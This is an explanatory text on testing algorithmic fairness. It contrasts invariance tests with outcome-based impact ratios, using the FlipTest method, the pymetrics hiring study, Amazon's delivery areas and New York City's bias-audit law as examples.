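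A model can fail a fairness test because the tester picked the wrong relation, as may have happened in the pilot study. Wu and colleagues trained three models on a dataset of 303 heart patients and required the predicted risk of heart disease to stay the same when they swapped the patient's sex. The models violated this requirement for 87%, 64% and 28% of the 61 test patients. But men tend to develop coronary heart disease earlier than women, so a good model should probably respond to sex here. The violations may show only that the models had learned this difference.

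The violation rates also depend on the tolerance of 0.05. Suppose a model multiplies the odds of heart disease by 2.7 for men. Changing a patient's sex from female to male then raises a predicted risk of 50% to 73%, which is a violation, but raises a risk of 1% to only 2.7%, which is within the tolerance. The model treats sex the same way in both cases, so a high violation rate may partly mean that many patients have risks that aren't close to 0% or 100%.

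Accuracy alone can't settle whether a model may use an attribute. Suppose women repay 95% of loans and men repay 92%. A lender could predict repayment slightly better by using sex, but it would then refuse some men because of what other men had done. An accurate prediction in medicine usually benefits the patient, whereas in lending it mainly benefits the lender, which makes the use of sex much harder to defend. A tester should therefore be able to say who benefits from a model's dependence on an attribute before calling it faulty or justified.

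### Who a difference harms

The same violation can harm different people, depending on what people do with the model's output. According to *FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019), Chicago collected arrest data to identify people likely to be involved in a violent crime, as either victim or perpetrator. An undeserved high score is a burden if the police use it as a reason to watch someone, but if the city uses the scores to offer help, the person with an undeserved low score loses out.

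Even a loan approval can harm the applicant. If neither the woman in the earlier example nor her male counterpart can afford the $10,000 loan, the model's "favourable" decision to approve him puts him in debt.

In hiring, the harm depends on whether anyone reviews the model's decision and on how many other chances the applicant has. The best evidence is *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a study of about 4.2 million job applications that a single company, pymetrics, screened for 156 employers. Each position received 2,404 applications on average, far too many for a recruiter to read, so an applicant whom the software did not recommend was very likely to be rejected.

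The same people also tended to fail repeatedly. Among those who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. The software turned down 41.8% of applications on average, so if its decisions had been independent, the share would have been roughly 0.418⁴, or 3%. Bommasani and colleagues repeated the comparison more carefully, using each position's own rejection rate, and still found more applicants rejected everywhere than chance would produce. They did not find this pattern in the data from Kline, Rose and Walters, whose invented applicants applied to 108 companies that did not all use the same vendor.

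The pattern probably arises because pymetrics reused a person's test results for 330 days and scored them with similar models. In 42 cases, different companies used the same model. A flaw in a shared model may therefore keep an applicant from getting many interviews rather than just one. Bommasani and colleagues note that long unemployment drains savings and damages health, and that repeated rejection leads some people to stop looking for work.

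### Passing the test with a 50-point gap

Satisfying the invariance relation does not rule out large gaps between groups. Suppose a lender approves anyone with high savings and refuses everyone else. It receives 100 applications from each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High savings, approved | 80 | 30 |
| Low savings, refused | 20 | 70 |

Changing the recorded group doesn't change anyone's savings, so it doesn't alter any of the 200 decisions. The causal discrimination score is zero, but the approval rates differ by 50 percentage points.

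This is consistent with the theorem that the group score can never exceed the causal score, because Galhotra and colleagues proved it for the full input domain, where every member of one group has an otherwise identical counterpart in the other. Here, group A has 80 high savers and group B has 30, so 50 of group A's high savers have no counterpart. On the full domain, half of each group would have high savings, both approval rates would be 50%, and both scores would be zero.

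A short calculation shows what the test leaves out. Let p_A(u) and p_B(u) be the shares of each group that have the unprotected features u. The difference between the approval rates is then

∑ p_B(u)·[f(u, A) − f(u, B)] + ∑ f(u, A)·[p_A(u) − p_B(u)],

where both sums run over all values of u. The first sum is the effect of the recorded group on members of group B. It can't be larger than the share of group B whose decision changes with the recorded group. The second sum comes from differences in the groups' features. On the full domain, the features have the same distribution in both groups, so the second sum is zero and only the first remains. For the lender, the first sum is zero and the second is 1 × (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.50.

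Changing the recorded group can reveal only the first sum. To find the second, a tester needs to know the features of real applicants in each group.

Whether the 50-point gap is unfair is a separate question. People with savings are more likely to be able to repay, so the lender has a reason for its rule. But savings may also be a proxy for group membership, and group B may have lower savings because of past discrimination. Black and colleagues note that the law in many countries covers such cases without requiring proof that the protected attribute caused the decision. These cases are called disparate impact in American law and indirect discrimination in British law. A company may be able to justify the gap by showing a "business necessity". The tester therefore has to ask whether the output should depend on savings, just as they had to ask about group membership.

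### Amazon's delivery areas

Amazon's same-day delivery software had such a gap in 2016. It did not use race, but it often left out a minority neighbourhood while including every neighbourhood around it. Politicians and residents in Massachusetts, New York and Illinois demanded the service for the excluded parts of Boston, New York City and Chicago, and Amazon agreed within days.

Galhotra and colleagues write that Themis could have detected the problem before release, but only its apparent group score could have done so. The causal score would have been zero because race was not an input. Randomly generated areas would also have hidden the problem, because their features would have had no connection with race. A tester would have had to run the software on real neighbourhoods, add census data on race, and compare the share of each racial group that got the service.

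Even then, the tester would have needed to look at why the areas differed. Amazon might have had commercial reasons for leaving out a distant suburb. Those reasons are less convincing for a neighbourhood surrounded by areas Amazon's vans already served.

### Matching people across groups

An approval rate shows that a gap exists, but not who is affected or which features produce it. FlipTest, the method that Black and colleagues present, tries to answer both questions by comparing each person with a similar real or realistic person from the other group. For a hiring model, it works as follows:

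1. Take the same number of women and men from the data.
2. Choose a measure of how different two people are. Black and colleagues add up the differences across all features and square the total.
3. Pair every woman with one man, using each man once, so that the sum of the differences over all pairs is as small as possible. Mathematicians call this an optimal transport mapping.
4. Run the model on both members of each pair.
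5. Collect the women whose result differs from their counterpart's. This is the flipset. The negative flipset contains women whom the model rejects although it accepts their counterparts, and the positive flipset contains women whom it accepts although it rejects their counterparts.
6. For each flipset, calculate how the women differ from their counterparts on each feature, and how consistently. The features with the largest differences are the likeliest explanations.

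In the savings example, FlipTest would pair the 30 high savers in group B with high savers in group A, and 20 of B's low savers with A's low savers. It would have to pair B's other 50 low savers with high savers, because only high savers would be left in group A. These 50 form the negative flipset, and all of them differ from their counterparts in savings. The positive flipset is empty. FlipTest would therefore find the gap and its source without changing anyone's recorded group.

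The difference in size between the two flipsets always equals the difference in the number of approvals, even if the pairs are random. The size difference therefore adds nothing to a comparison of approval rates. Careful matching matters for identifying the people and features involved.

Black and colleagues tested this on a hiring model whose designers had tried to equalize the hiring rates of men and women. The model received only hair length and work experience, so a tester had no sex field to change. It hired 27% of men and 30% of women. But among 10,000 women, FlipTest found 715 whom the model rejected while hiring their male counterparts, and 1,215 whom it hired while rejecting their male counterparts. The 715 rejected women had much less work experience than their counterparts, which most employers would consider a fair reason. The 1,215 hired women had slightly less experience than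 their counterparts but much longer hair, which the model had learned to use as a proxy for being a woman.

The flipset sizes are approximate. With an exact matching, they would differ by about 300 women, to match the 3-point gap in hiring rates, but the reported difference is 500. Pairing thousands of people exactly takes too much computation, and the pairs change a lot from one sample to another, so Black and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network to turn each woman's record into that of a similar, realistic man. When they mapped a group onto an identical one, each flipset still contained about 3% of the people, though it should have been nearly empty. A small flipset may therefore be an error of the method.

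For a second test, Black and colleagues used the Chicago data to build a classifier that relied only on age and drug arrests, which made it biased against Black people. It classified 3,683 Black people as high-risk, and 1,290 of them had white counterparts whom it classified as low-risk. The reverse was true for only four people. FlipTest also correctly identified drug arrests as the main difference between the 1,290 and their counterparts.

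FlipTest can produce strange pairs when the groups are very different. The people whose original Chicago score was high included 5,335 Black people of widely varying ages and 629 white people who were nearly all young. FlipTest therefore matched some older Black people with young white people, and most of the resulting differences in classification were probably due to age. As with counterfactual fairness, someone has to judge whether the comparison is reasonable. On the law school data from Kusner and colleagues, FlipTest identified 835 people and the causal model identified 811.

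Black and colleagues state that a person in the flipset is not necessarily a victim of discrimination. FlipTest identifies cases for a closer look, and people who know the field decide whether experience, savings or drug arrests should count.

### Screening applicants with games

The pymetrics study shows how large such effects can be in a system that employers used. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The model then scored every applicant from 0 to 1 and recommended those above 0.5.

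Race was not an input, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model before using it. But if an employer's current staff were mostly white, and racial groups differed slightly in how they played the games, a model could still learn to rate results higher if they were more common among white applicants.

Bommasani and colleagues obtained the records of 3.4 million people who applied to 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could not edit or block the research. About 40% of the applicants had stated their race, and the analysis of racial differences covers only them. For each racial group and each position with enough applicants, the researchers did the following:

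1. Calculate the group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants that the model recommended.
2. Divide this by the rate of the most selected group to get the impact ratio.
3. Report adverse impact if the ratio is below 0.8 and the difference is statistically significant. This is the "four-fifths rule" from American employment guidelines.
4. Apply a correction for testing hundreds of positions, which keeps the expected share of false alarms among the reported positions to at most 5%.

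| Group | Selection rate, all positions together | Ratio to the white rate | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% |

When all positions are pooled, every group easily passes the four-fifths rule. Researchers from pymetrics had found the same result in an earlier analysis. But 14.7% of applications from Asian applicants and 25.9% of those from Black applicants went to positions with adverse impact against their group.

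At those positions, the models would have recommended another 29,320 applications from Asian candidates and 11,513 from Black candidates if they had selected them at the same rate as the most selected group. The Asian shortfall is spread over 115,317 applications, so the average gap in selection rate was about 25 percentage points. These figures count applications, so one person may appear more than once, and a recommended candidate did not necessarily get the job. The figures may be slightly too high, because the most selected group at a position may have led partly by chance. They are more likely too low, because most applicants did not state their race.

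The shortfall disappeared in the overall figures because it was concentrated in a minority of positions. Asian candidates submitted about 782,000 applications, so 29,320 more recommendations would have raised their overall selection rate by only 3.7 points, from 53.3% to 57.0%. They would have failed the four-fifths rule overall only if their rate had been below 46.6%. Grouping the positions by occupation still hid nearly all the cases, except in architecture and engineering, where the impact ratio was 0.79 for Asian applicants and 0.65 for Black applicants.

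Bommasani and colleagues argue that pooling selection rates across jobs is wrong because the American guidelines apply to each job separately. They give the example of software that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses. The pooled rates look fair if the numbers balance.

A test that changed the recorded race would have found none of these disparities. As with Amazon's software, race was not an input, so the causal score would have been zero for all 1,746 positions.

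A tester could have changed the game results instead, for example by raising a person's measured processing speed. This would have shown which traits each model relied on, but not whether those traits differed between racial groups. Only data on real players can show that. With such data, the tester could have used FlipTest to find the gaps and the game results associated with them.

Changing one thing at a time did help answer a different question, whether some people would fail everywhere. Bommasani and colleagues kept each person's game results fixed and changed the model. They ran 495 models on 939 people, and everyone got a recommendation from at least 52 models. But in a simulation, people applying to a random selection of suitable jobs needed 25 applications to bring their chance of failing everywhere below 0.1%. If the models' decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough.

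Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well the applicants would have done the jobs, so they can't say whether the games selected better workers or whether a less discriminatory test would have worked equally well. Adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation under American law, but it doesn't prove that an employer acted illegally.

### What the rules measure

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers in the city from using an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. Enforcement began on July 5, 2023, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.

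The audit uses outcomes, as the pymetrics study did. Under NYC DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), the auditor calculates a selection rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic category, then divides each rate by the highest one to get an impact ratio. For tools that only give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median in place of the selection rate. An earlier draft of the rule used average scores instead, according to National Law Review's *NYC Issues Proposed Rules for Its Automated Employment Decision Tools Law*.

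The ratio of women's to men's selection rates at the median can differ from the ratio at a selective employer's cutoff. Suppose men's scores average 60 and women's average 57.8, both with a standard deviation of 15. About 53% of men and 47% of women score above the median, a ratio of 0.89. If the employer interviews only people who score above 85, the rates are 4.8% and 3.5%, and the ratio falls to 0.73.

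The audit and the invariance relation can each miss a problem that the other detects, so an employer that wants to find both problems has to run both kinds of test. The lender with the savings rule satisfies the invariance relation but has an impact ratio of 30/80, or 0.375. Llama-3.1-8B often changed its decision when the applicant's name changed, but the race gap was only 3 points. A model with that gap would meet the four-fifths standard unless it accepted fewer than about 15% of applicants.

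Local Law 144 audits may also miss the pattern found in the pymetrics data. The city lets a vendor combine data from several employers, and Bommasani and colleagues point out that the official example appears to merge all positions into one calculation. They recommend calculating the ratios for each position.

A low ratio does not by itself stop an employer from using the tool, because the city's guidance does not require employers to act on audit results, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. However, ignoring a bad result has become riskier. Paul, Weiss' *New York State and City Employment Law Update January 2026* (2026) reports that the state's Human Rights Law now explicitly prohibits neutral employment practices with a discriminatory impact, whatever the employer intended. Federal policy is moving in the other direction, since a 2025 executive order put the idea of disparate-impact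 liability under scrutiny.

In December 2025, the State Comptroller called enforcement of the city's law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance checks among the reasons. Employers can also decide whether the law covers their software, so when there is no audit, it is hard to tell whether the law required one.

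This may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), published in November, reports that the department has gained money, staff and a new research and analytics division, and has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. It also advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

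The European Union's AI Act classifies software for recruiting and selecting workers as high-risk. Its requirements for these systems include risk management, data governance, technical documentation and human oversight, but it does not set a required impact ratio or an equivalent of the four-fifths rule. Employers and vendors will therefore have to choose their own measures and be able to defend them.

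These duties do not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amendment, now in force, has moved their start date from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. According to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*, the delay is meant to allow time to prepare technical standards and other support.

The same amendment gives companies a broader legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This matters more for outcome measures than for the invariance relation. A tester can change a name or sex field without knowing anything about real applicants, but needs to know their sex or race to calculate a selection rate. In the pymetrics data, race was missing for 60% of applicants.
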